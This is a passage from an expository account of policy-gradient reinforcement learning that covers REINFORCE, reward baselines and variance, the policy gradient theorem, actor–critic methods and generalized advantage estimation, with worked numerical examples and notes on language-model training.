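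Williams noted that this trial-and-error approach makes no use of what is known about how the units are connected. Backpropagation uses that knowledge, so only the outputs need to vary at random for the network to explore. This makes the method usable for a language model, which has billions of weights but makes only one random choice per token.

### False maxima and the first entropy bonus

Williams tested REINFORCE on networks with several layers and on recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into later steps. The tasks had known correct answers, but the networks received only a reward. Learning was generally very slow even when it succeeded, whether or not the task was divided into episodes. Success often depended on choosing the reward carefully, because the more obvious choices had severe false maxima. At a false maximum, no small change to the weights improves the expected reward,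 although a much better solution exists. The associative reward-penalty rule generally found solutions even with the simpler rewards.

Two units are enough to produce a false maximum. Suppose the reward is 1 if both units output 1, 0.6 if both output 0, and 0 if they differ. If the second unit outputs 1 with probability p, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the first unit's probability of outputting 1 is p − 0.6(1 − p), or 1.6p − 0.6, which is negative when p is below 0.375. If both probabilities start at 0.2, both derivatives are negative, so following the gradient lowers both probabilities toward 0 and the expected reward approaches 0.6 instead of 1.

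Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried several variants of REINFORCE on a set of test functions. A number of them performed about as well as the best methods from an earlier study of the same functions on several of the tasks. One variant, REINFORCE/MENT, included an *entropy* term in the reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p, it is

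H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and zero when the output is certain. Rewarding entropy encourages the network to keep trying alternatives. This variant did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Later policy-gradient algorithms adopted the same idea under the name *entropy bonus*.

In the two-unit example, adding 0.25 times the entropy of each unit changes the derivative at p = 0.2 from −0.28 to about 0.07. Following the gradient now raises both probabilities to about 0.98. They stop short of 1 because the entropy bonus also penalises certainty about the right answer.

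### Settling on the wrong action

Williams used the analogy of a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers to explain how a rule can improve on average and still fail. For example, a walker might step up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, stopping at either barrier. With both barriers three steps away, 23 per cent of walks end at the lower one. With barriers ten steps away, only 1.7 per cent do, but the average walk takes 48 steps instead of 8. Smaller learning steps similarly make failure rarer and learning slower.

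In the two-action rule above, failure can be permanent because each reward for the worse action also reduces the chance of trying the better one. Suppose the better action always earns 1, the worse always earns 0.9, and both start with probability 0.5. With α = 0.1, each choice of the worse action multiplies the probability of the better one by 0.91. If the unit keeps choosing the worse action, this probability shrinks so quickly that the unit may never try the better one. This happens in about 0.15 per cent of runs, and in about 25 per cent with α = 0.5. A baseline between 0.9 and 1 removes the problem here because the worse action then receives a negative signal. Williams reported that adaptive baselines, such as the running average of past rewards in Sutton's "reinforcement comparison", could greatly speed up learning.

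Williams seems to have been the first to handle continuous actions by having a unit learn both the mean and the standard deviation of a normal distribution. With a baseline, a better-than-usual result moves the mean towards the value just tried. It also reduces the standard deviation if that value was within one standard deviation of the mean, and increases it if the value was further away. The search therefore closes in on a peak, provided the peak is broad enough. But a similar failure appeared in simulations with non-negative rewards and no baseline, where the standard deviation could shrink to zero before the mean had reached any peak.

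Williams conjectured that REINFORCE usually converges to a local maximum, with a small chance of stopping at some other point where the network's behaviour no longer varies. In *Local and Global Optimization Algorithms for Generalized Learning Automata* (1995), Phansalkar and Thathachar confirmed that REINFORCE performs gradient ascent but showed that its weights can grow without limit. For example, if one of a logistic unit's actions is always better, expected reward keeps rising as that action's probability approaches 1, but the probability reaches 1 only at an infinite weight, so no finite weight is best. They constrained the algorithm to prevent this and showed that the modified version finds local optima. They also gave a version that adds random disturbances and converges to the global maximum.

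### Why value-based methods dominated the 1990s

During the 1990s, value-based methods such as Q-learning largely displaced policy-gradient methods, partly for theoretical reasons. Sutton (1988) had proved convergence and optimality in important special cases for *temporal-difference* methods, which learn to predict returns by comparing successive predictions. REINFORCE had no comparable result in 1992.

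Value methods also dealt with the two practical weaknesses that Williams had reported. If a chess program blunders on move 30 and loses, a good value estimate drops at that move, which identifies the mistake. Episodic REINFORCE blames every move in the game equally. Value methods can also learn more from each sample. Q-learning can use actions chosen by an older policy, whereas plain REINFORCE needs fresh samples after every update.

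The change shows in the literature of the time. *REINFORCE Algorithms* (Kaelbling, 1996), an entry in a survey of reinforcement learning, takes up three short paragraphs and presents the method as a way of maximising immediate reward. Northeastern University's *Publications of Ronald J. Williams Available for Downloading* includes his later papers on Q-learning, planning and temporal-difference control, but none after 1992 mainly about REINFORCE. In one of them, from 1994, Williams and Leemon Baird calculated how much return a system can lose by choosing the action that looks best under an imperfect value function. Problems with approximate values also led Sutton, McAllester and colleagues back to policies in 1999, in the work that introduced the term "policy gradient methods".

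## Baselines and the variance of the estimate

In the two-reply example, the true gradient is 0.16, but the estimates from single samples are 2.2 and −8. Most of this noise comes from the size of the rewards. Both replies earn at least 10, but only the difference of 1 between them matters for choosing the better one. Under Williams's rule, a program can subtract a baseline b from the reward r, which makes the estimate (r − b) ∇log π_θ(a). A well-chosen baseline removes most of the noise without changing the average estimate.

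### Why the average stays the same

Subtracting b changes the average estimate by −b times the average score. The average score is zero:

E[∇log π_θ(a)] = Σ_a π_θ(a) × ∇π_θ(a) / π_θ(a) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities add up to 1, so when one action's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount. This holds separately for each prompt or state, so the baseline can differ between them. It can also depend on past rewards or even be random, as long as it is independent of the action being judged.

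If the baseline b depends on the sampled action, it can't be taken outside the sum over actions. The subtracted term becomes Σ_a b(a) ∇π_θ(a), which is the gradient of the average baseline and is generally not zero. In the extreme case where the baseline equals the action's own reward, every estimate is zero and the policy never changes.

A milder version of this error occurs when a program generates a group of G replies to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for each. Each reply's own reward then has weight 1/G in its baseline, which shrinks the average estimate to (G − 1)/G of the true gradient, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. With four replies, the average estimate would be 0.12 instead of 0.16. The direction is still correct, so the error acts like a lower learning rate. Averaging only the other replies' rewards avoids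 it.

### How much noise a baseline removes

The table shows the estimates in the two-reply example for four baselines. The model writes A with probability 0.8, and the scores are 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Baseline | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | −8 | 0.16 | 4.08 |
| 9.6 | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
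| 10.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Without a baseline, a program would have to average about 650 replies to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. Using the mean reward, 10.8, as the baseline reduces that number to two or three.

A single baseline for all prompts reduces the variance less than a separate baseline for each prompt. Suppose the replies to a second, harder prompt earn 3 and 2, again with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The average reward over both prompts is 6.8. If this average is the baseline for both, each update makes the sampled reply more probable for the first prompt and less probable for the second. The standard deviation of the gradient estimate is 1.36 for the first prompt and 1.84 for the second. Using each prompt's own mean reward as its baseline reduces both to 0.24.

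The standard reinforcement learning textbook tests a baseline on a short corridor with three positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1. In the middle position the controls are reversed, so "right" moves left, and the learner can't tell the positions apart. The policy is therefore a single probability of choosing "right". The best probability is about 0.59, which gives an average return of −11.6. Every return is negative, so without a baseline each update makes the chosen action less probable, even when it was the better choice.

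The experiment compared plain REINFORCE with a version whose baseline was a single number, adjusted towards the observed returns. Averaged over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the version with the baseline learned much faster. Its policy step size was 16 times as large (2⁻⁹ against 2⁻¹³), but 2⁻¹³ was the best step size for plain REINFORCE, to the nearest power of two.

### The baseline with the least variance

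Write s for the score of one parameter. The variance of the estimate is

Var = E[(r − b)² s²] − (∇J)².

The second term doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives E[(r − b) s²] = 0, and therefore

b* = E[r s²] / E[s²].

The baseline b* is an average of the rewards, with each action weighted by its probability times its squared score. The squared scores are 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.032 and 0.128, so B has four times the weight of A, and b* = 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.2.

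The ordinary mean gives A four times the weight of B. It is not optimal because the score multiplies whatever part of the reward the baseline leaves over. An error of 1 in the baseline changes the estimate by 0.2 when the model writes A and by 0.8 when it writes B, so the best baseline lies closer to B's reward. The gap between the two baselines is

b* − E[r] = Cov(r, s²) / E[s²],

which is −0.6 here. The mean is therefore optimal when rewards are uncorrelated with squared scores.

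The variance is exactly zero in this example because, with two replies, fixed rewards and one parameter, some baseline always makes the two estimates equal. A single baseline generally can't do this for three or more replies.

In a network with many parameters, each parameter has a different optimal baseline, and Williams's rule allows for this by giving every weight its own b_ij. The usual simplification is to use one baseline for all parameters and replace s² with the squared length of the whole score vector. Even this baseline is awkward to compute for a language model, because ordinary backpropagation returns the gradient summed over a batch, not the length of each reply's score vector.

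### From reinforcement comparison to the optimal baseline

Richard Sutton introduced *reinforcement comparison* in his 1984 doctoral thesis. The program keeps a running average of past rewards,

r̄ ← r̄ + c(r − r̄),

with c between 0 and 1, and compares each new reward with the average as it stood before that reward arrived. With r̄ = 10 and c = 0.1, a reward of 11 counts as +1, and the average then moves to 10.1. Sutton compared several learning rules on tasks with a single random unit, and, as Williams reports, REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison beat all the others.

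Williams concluded from many simulations that an adaptive baseline can change the qualitative behaviour of learning as well as its speed. With two actions and fixed positive rewards, any baseline between the two rewards prevents the learner from settling permanently on the worse action, but Williams had no theory for choosing among these baselines. He considered choosing the one that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate in 1986, and Peter Dayan studied this option more fully in 1990.

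Dayan found that the best baseline for two actions weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action, which gives 10.2 in the two-reply example. In Dayan's simulations, learning was slightly faster with this baseline than with the mean. Williams thought that no one had yet shown a convincing advantage, and noted that this baseline is harder to estimate than the mean.

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to justify using the average reward as a baseline to minimise variance. They studied tasks that run indefinitely, using an algorithm that credits each reward to all earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor γ per step. As γ approaches 1, the best constant baseline, b*, approaches the long-run average reward. This happens because each action's score multiplies rewards from many later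 steps, most of which barely depend on that action, so the correlation that makes b* differ from the mean becomes negligible.

On a three-state test system, Weaver and Tao computed 300 gradient estimates for each of a range of baselines. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average reward at γ = 0.99. They also trained 200 controllers, half with the average-reward baseline and half without, to swing up an acrobot, a two-link robot resembling a gymnast on a high bar. All but a few of the controllers trained with the baseline matched the best hand-written one, a level that training reached far less reliably without it.

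Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, placed baselines within a general statistical method, the *control variate*. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second quantity that fluctuates with it and whose average is known. Here the second quantity is b times the score, whose average is zero. They derived the optimal baseline for each state and the cost of using any other. In the one-parameter notation, for independent samples, the cost is

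Var(b) − Var(b*) = E[s²] (b − b*)².

In the two-reply example, with the mean reward as the baseline, this is 0.16 × 0.6² = 0.0576, the square of 0.24. They showed that a popular constant baseline, the average value over all states, can be suboptimal. This is compatible with Weaver and Tao's theorem, which concerns the limit as γ approaches 1.

A language model that receives one score for a complete reply is closer to Dayan's case, because the whole reply can count as a single action. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the same b* for this setting and notes that the widely used mean reward is not the optimal constant baseline.

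### Equal variance, different outcomes

Many researchers treated variance reduction as the only purpose of a baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this view by comparing baselines with equal variance. The variance depends only on the baseline's squared distance from b*, the minimum-variance baseline, so baselines the same distance above and below b* give equally noisy estimates.

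The baselines 9.6 and 10.8 in the table are such a pair. With 10.8, both possible updates make the better reply, A, more probable. With 9.6, writing B makes the model more likely to write B again, which Chung and colleagues call *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, most sampled actions earn less than the baseline and become less probable, so the policy keeps trying alternatives.

Their main experiment had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose them with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent. They trained it with the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that, in this simple setting, divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. They ran it 15 times with each baseline:

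- With b* − 0.5, the policy quickly became almost certain of one action, and in some runs that was the second-best.
- With b* + 0.5, which has the same variance, every run reached the best action.
- With b* itself, some runs still ended on the second-best action.
- With the mean reward, every run reached the best action, though sometimes slowly.

Chung and colleagues then proved that in such a problem the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leading to a permanently worse policy, while a noisier baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. The noisier baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, for example at 0.85. Every update then makes the best action more likely, because choosing it raises its probability and choosing either of the others lowers theirs. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the second-best reward, and then each choice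 of the second-best action makes that action more likely. A program can't normally set its baseline at 0.85, since it would have to know the rewards beforehand, but the proof shows that lower variance does not guarantee a better result.

It also gives a reason to prefer the mean reward. As training proceeds, good actions usually become probable and their scores small, so rewards and squared scores become negatively correlated and the mean rises above b*. In the two-reply example, the mean is 10.8 and b* is 10.2. Early in training, the mean can be below b*. If A had a probability of 0.2, the mean would be 10.2 and b* would be 10.8.

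### Williams's random walk reconsidered

These failures have the same cause as the failure that Williams compared to a biased random walk. Williams was analysing linear reward-inaction, which is a natural-gradient rule. For a single parameter, the natural gradient divides the update by the average squared score. When the parameter is the probability p itself, the average squared score is 1/(p(1 − p)), so this multiplies the update by p(1 − p), the factor in reward-inaction's learning rate.

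Williams expected the same permanent failure from a unit that sets p through a single bias weight, but Chung and colleagues proved that a logistic unit with ordinary REINFORCE updates converges in probability to the better action in a problem with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0. (Rewards of 11 and 10 without a baseline give the same updates as rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −10.) In their simulations, however, the policy could remain near the worse action for a long time when the baseline was negative. With the natural gradient and a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worse action, depending on the step size.

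The difference is how fast the neglected action's probability, p, falls. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows what happens when a policy keeps choosing one action and the total probability of the others shrinks with the number of steps, t. If that probability shrinks like 1/t or more slowly, the policy will, with probability 1, eventually try another action. If it shrinks fast enough, for instance like 1/t², the policy may never do so. Under ordinary REINFORCE with a logistic unit, each mistaken update gets smaller as p approaches zero, and p falls roughly like 1/t. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, p falls exponentially.

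Subtracting the mean reward slows the natural gradient to the 1/t rate. When the policy is nearly certain of one action, the mean nearly equals that action's reward, so r − b is close to zero and repeating the action barely changes the policy. Without a baseline, each update would use the action's full reward. Mei and colleagues proved that, with the mean reward as baseline and a suitable learning rate, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1. Lower variance can't explain the baseline's effect, because the variance of the update grows without limit as some action's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline.

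The guaranteed result can take many updates to appear. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. Individual rewards were very noisy, and the policy began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action. It took about 8 million updates to move away from that action. The proof also assumes that the exact mean reward is known and that each action has its own adjustable parameter. Language-model training uses an estimate of the mean, and all replies share the model's parameters.

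For tasks with several steps, the evidence is experimental. Chung and colleagues placed a learner in a grid of four rooms. The two rooms next to the start contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. They calculated the action values exactly, so errors in estimated returns could not affect the comparison. Policies trained with low baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance value, the learner ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines generally earned more, but stayed too random to become optimal.

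Chung and colleagues also showed that a program can avoid the problem by sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every action often enough, and correcting for the difference between the policies with importance ratios. The natural gradient then converges to the best action in single-step problems that have only one, for any bounded baseline.

### Baselines for language models

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 makes correct answers more probable and incorrect ones less probable. Reward-model scores have no natural cutoff between good and bad replies, so the choice of baseline determines which mediocre replies become more probable.

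Some of the noise is beyond the reach of any baseline. Gong and colleagues consider a batch of B prompts with G replies each, in which the baseline for every reply is the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is

c_1/B + c_2/(BG) + c_3/(BG(G − 1)).

The constant c_1 measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, c_2 is the noise that would remain if the program knew each prompt's exact mean reward, and c_3 is the extra noise from estimating that mean. A baseline affects only the c_2 and c_3 terms, and reducing the c_1 term requires more prompts.

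*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) studies training that aims to make the best of K replies as good as possible. An existing method, PKPO, scores each reply by how much it is expected to improve on the best of K − 1 others. This score is never negative, so PKPO never discourages a sampled reply, just as in the two-reply example without a baseline. Takashiro and colleagues added a baseline that makes the scores in each group average zero while keeping the gradient estimate unbiased.

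For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the baseline reduced gradient variance by an average of 77.4 per cent during training. The share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts was 2.4 per cent higher than with PKPO, and 5.2 per cent higher for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The new baseline both lowered the variance and allowed negative updates, so these results can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring each contribution would require a comparison like Chung and colleagues', using baselines of equal variance, one above the optimum and one below it.

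## Assigning credit over time: the policy gradient theorem and actor–critic methods

Episodic REINFORCE multiplies the score of every action by the total reward. If a chess program receives −1 for a loss, even the good moves in that game become less probable. The update is still correct on average, because good moves occur more often in games that end well, but the errors take many games to cancel. A program can reduce this noise by ignoring rewards that an action could not have influenced. It can also learn a value function and use it to judge each action before the episode ends.

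### Rewards from before the action

An action can't affect rewards that have already arrived. The program can therefore multiply each score by the return from that step onwards, known as the *reward-to-go*, instead of the total reward. Without discounting,

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

The omitted terms average zero. A reward r_k from a step before t is already fixed when the policy reaches state s_t, and the score of the next action averages zero, so their product does too. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, credit Williams with this simplification. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove more generally that subtracting any quantity, such as a baseline, that depends only on s_t and earlier states and actions leaves the average update unchanged.

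Suppose an episode consists of ten independent decisions, each with its own logistic parameter. At each decision, the policy chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0. The true gradient for each parameter is 0.25. Multiplying the last action's score by the total reward gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with 0.25 when the score is multiplied by only the last reward.

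For the last action, subtracting the average total reward, 5, from the total reward reduces the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from 2.6 to 0.75. Using only the last reward and subtracting 0.5 reduces it to zero. For the first action, the reward-to-go is the total reward, so the standard deviation stays at 0.75 even with the baseline. The remaining noise comes from the nine later decisions.

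When a language model receives a single reward at the end of its reply, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so every token's reward-to-go is the full reward. Dropping earlier terms does affect the KL penalty, because PPO usually subtracts a separate penalty at each token, as Lambert describes. A token's update then includes the penalties for that token and later ones, but not earlier ones.

### The policy gradient theorem

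One example is a task with two decisions. At the first decision, the policy continues with probability p and otherwise stops. If it continues, it makes the right choice at the second decision with probability q and earns a reward of 1. Every other outcome earns 0. The probabilities are p = σ(θ_1) and q = σ(θ_2), where σ is the logistic function and θ_1 and θ_2 are the policy's parameters. The expected reward is pq, so its derivatives are p(1 − p)q with respect to θ_1 and pq(1 − q) with respect to θ_2.

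The *policy gradient theorem* of Sutton and colleagues gives a formula for any such task:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a).

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t if the task is discounted. In the example, the policy always visits the first state, and the value of continuing from there is q, so the first state contributes 1 × p(1 − p) × q. The policy visits the second state with probability p, and the right choice there has value 1, so that state contributes p × q(1 − q) × 1. Both match the derivatives above.

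Raising θ_1 also makes visits to the second state more common. The formula still contains no derivative of d(s), because the value of continuing, q, already includes what happens in the second state. A term for the change in visits would count that effect twice.

The gradient is practical to estimate because it does not contain the derivative of the state distribution. Computing that derivative would require knowing how actions affect the environment. A program can estimate the sum in the theorem just by running the policy, which visits states in the proportions the sum requires.

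The proof starts from the value of a state, which is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a). The product rule gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a [ ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) + π_θ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a) ].

An action value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The parameters don't affect the reward for a given action or the probabilities of the next state, so ∇Q(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V at the next state. The gradient of V at a state s is therefore a local term, Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a), plus γ times the average gradient at the next state. If we repeatedly substitute this expression for the gradient at the next state, we get a sum of local terms from every state the policy can reach. At step t, each state's term is weighted by γ^t times the probability of being in that state. Adding up a state's weights over all steps gives d(s).

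A second version of the theorem covers tasks that never end, where the aim is to maximise the average reward per step. Here d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and Q measures how far later rewards exceed the average. Marbach and Tsitsiklis obtained this version first, in 1998. Sutton and colleagues extended the result to tasks with a designated starting state and gave simpler proofs.

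Replacing Q(s, a) in the theorem with a sampled return gives episodic REINFORCE again. Since the scores in each state average zero, a program can also replace Q(s, a) with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). An action with a positive advantage is better than the policy's average from that state, and the update makes it more probable. Schulman and colleagues note that the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, but a program has to estimate it.

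### When an approximation gives the exact gradient

Sutton and colleagues also asked what happens if a learned approximation, f_w(s, a), with its own parameters w, replaces the true action value. In general, errors in f_w make the gradient wrong. They proved that the gradient remains exact under two conditions:

- The derivative of f_w(s, a) with respect to w equals the score, ∇log π_θ(a | s). They call such an approximation *compatible* with the policy.
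- The parameters w have converged to a minimum of the squared error between f_w and the true action values, averaged over the states and actions that the current policy produces.

At such a minimum, the error Q − f_w is uncorrelated with the derivatives of f_w with respect to w. Under the first condition, these derivatives are the scores, so replacing Q with f_w does not change the average of value times score.

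For example, suppose a policy with one parameter chooses among three actions with equal probability, their scores are 1, 0 and −1, and their true values are 5, 0 and 1. The true gradient is (5 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 3 = 4/3. A compatible approximation has the form w times the score, and the best fit is w = 2, which gives 2, 0 and −2. This ranks the second action above the third, although their true advantages are −2 and −1 (the first action's is 3). The gradient computed from the approximation is still correct, because (2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + (−2) × (−1)) / 3 = 4/3.

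The scores average to zero under the policy in every state, so a compatible approximation that is linear in the scores does too. It therefore estimates advantages rather than full action values. According to Sutton and colleagues, Tsitsiklis pointed out that such linear approximations may be the only ones that satisfy the compatibility condition.

Their convergence theorem covers an algorithm that alternates between fitting f_w completely and taking one step along the resulting gradient. If rewards and the second derivatives of the policy are bounded, and the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, the gradient of expected reward converges to zero. This was the first convergence proof for a form of policy iteration with general differentiable function approximation. Value-based methods had no comparable guarantee. A tiny change in an estimated value can change which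 action looks best, and researchers had shown that Q-learning and similar methods could fail to settle on any policy even in simple problems.

The theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best possible policy. It also assumes exact averages and a complete fit before every policy update. Language-model training usually fits a neural network to predict V(s), using sampled replies and a limited number of steps, so the theorem does not cover it.

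### Actors and critics

Learning a policy and a value function together is older than the theorem. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Anderson built a system of neuron-like units that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal, which could arrive long after the mistake that caused it. One unit chose the pushes, and another learned to predict failure, so changes in the prediction gave the first unit immediate feedback. Baxter and Bartlett describe the first unit's learning rule as an earlier, thresholded relative of REINFORCE.

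In such *actor–critic* methods, the policy is the actor and the learned value function is the critic. The simplest modern version, which Sutton and Barto set out, computes the *temporal-difference error* after every step:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

The actor's update is δ_t times the score of the action. The critic's update moves V(s_t) towards r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)). Suppose a chess program's critic predicts a 60 per cent chance of winning before a move and 30 per cent after the opponent's reply. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and no discounting, δ_t is −0.3. The program can make that move less probable at once, even if it later wins the game, and then discard the data from that step. REINFORCE has to wait for the result of the game.

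Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1999 that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods that used value functions, and that it had received relatively little attention. They added that a learned value function seemed essential for rapid learning.

Their convergence theorem required the approximation to be fully fitted before each policy update. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms that update the actor and the critic continually, but on two time scales. The critic learns faster, so it can keep up with the values of a slowly changing policy. It uses temporal-difference learning, and its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features.

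Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that the choice of policy parameters determines which features the critic should have. The gradient depends only on the part of the action values that correlates with the scores, so the critic's features must be able to represent that part. The same relation between critic and policy makes an approximation compatible.

### Baselines and bootstrapping

A policy-gradient update can use a learned value function in two ways. When the function serves as a baseline, the program subtracts V(s_t) from the observed return, and the average update stays correct even if the prediction is very inaccurate. In *bootstrapping*, the program also replaces later rewards with a prediction, V(s_(t+1)). That prediction depends on the action just taken, so its errors can bias the update. Because of this difference, Sutton and Barto don't count REINFORCE with a learned baseline, which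 doesn't bootstrap, as an actor–critic method.

Suppose a policy with one logistic parameter chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. The episode succeeds 80 per cent of the time after A and 60 per cent of the time after B, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The true gradient is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.05. An estimate based on the observed result of one episode, with a baseline of 0.7, has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so it takes an average over about 20 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

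A perfect critic predicts 0.8 after A and 0.6 after B. Bootstrapping from these predictions gives an estimate of 0.05 every time. But if the critic wrongly predicts 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B, the average estimate is −0.05, and training favours the worse action. More episodes don't correct this unless they also improve the critic.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than variance because a biased update may fail to converge or may converge to a policy that isn't a local optimum. Sutton and Barto emphasise that bootstrapping often speeds up learning despite its bias. These views are compatible because the bias depends on how accurate the critic is, while the benefit depends on how noisy the returns are.

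### GPOMDP

Glynn's remedy for the growing variance in tasks that never end was to cut the run into cycles whenever the system returned to a particular state. Such returns may be rare in a large system, and a learner that sees only part of the state may not recognise them. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm GPOMDP avoids the need for cycles by gradually forgetting old actions. It keeps a running total of scores, called an *eligibility trace*:

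z ← βz + ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t),

where β is between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each new reward by the current trace and averages the products. With β = 0.9, an action's score has about 35 per cent of its original weight after ten further steps. The algorithm stores only two numbers per policy parameter, one for the trace and one for the average. An alternative method, which keeps the last n scores and drops older ones, needs memory that grows with n.

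Forgetting old actions introduces bias because it neglects their delayed effects. Baxter and Bartlett proved that this bias disappears as β approaches 1. The estimate is already close to the true gradient when 1/(1 − β) is large compared with the system's *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the system. The variance also grows with 1/(1 − β), so a shorter mixing time allows a smaller β and less noisy estimates. GPOMDP uses no critic, so its bias comes only from β.

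### Generalized advantage estimation

One-step bootstrapping relies heavily on the critic, while a full return contains the noise of every later action. A program can choose a point in between by using k observed rewards before it relies on a prediction:

Â_t^(k) = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) r_(t+k−1) + γ^k V(s_(t+k)) − V(s_t).

This k-step estimate is also a sum of temporal-difference errors. For k = 2,

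δ_t + γ δ_(t+1) = [r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)] + γ [r_(t+1) + γ V(s_(t+2)) − V(s_(t+1))].

The two terms γ V(s_(t+1)) cancel, which leaves the two-step estimate. In general, Â_t^(k) = δ_t + γ δ_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) δ_(t+k−1).

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) averages the estimates for all k instead of choosing one. The one-step estimate has weight 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error δ_(t+l) appears in every estimate with more than l steps. The weights of those estimates add up to

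(1 − λ)(λ^l + λ^(l+1) + …) = λ^l.

Therefore

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + … = δ_t + γλ Â_(t+1).

The last form lets a program compute all the advantages in one pass, from the end of the episode to the beginning. At λ = 0 only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1 the predictions for later states cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t). Kimura and Kobayashi published the formula in 1998 and Wawrzyński in 2009, but Schulman and colleagues gave a more general analysis and applied it to large neural networks.

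Suppose a language model writes three tokens and receives a final reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. With γ = 1, the temporal-difference errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The table shows the advantages for several values of λ.

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
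| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, the second token receives the most credit because the prediction rose most after it. With λ = 1, the first token receives the most because its advantage is the full difference between the final reward and the initial prediction.

Suppose the critic should have predicted 0.8 before the second token instead of 0.6. With λ = 0, the correct advantages for the first two tokens would be 0.3 and 0.1, so the critic's error has moved credit from the first token to the second. The error does not bias the second token's gradient estimate, because the prediction is only a baseline there, but it does bias the first token's. With λ = 1, correcting the prediction would leave the first token's advantage at 0.5 and change only the second token's, from 0.4 to 0.2.

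If the critic's predictions are exact, every later temporal-difference error averages zero whatever the current action was, so reducing their weight removes noise without adding bias. By contrast, a discount γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, because it drops real effects that arrive more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps later. Schulman and colleagues suggest this is why the best λ in their experiments was much lower than the best γ.

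They tested GAE on simulated control tasks, using networks with three hidden layers for most of them. On cart-pole balancing, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot with 10 actuated joints, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. After 1,000 rounds of training, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time, the robot ran with a fast and stable gait.

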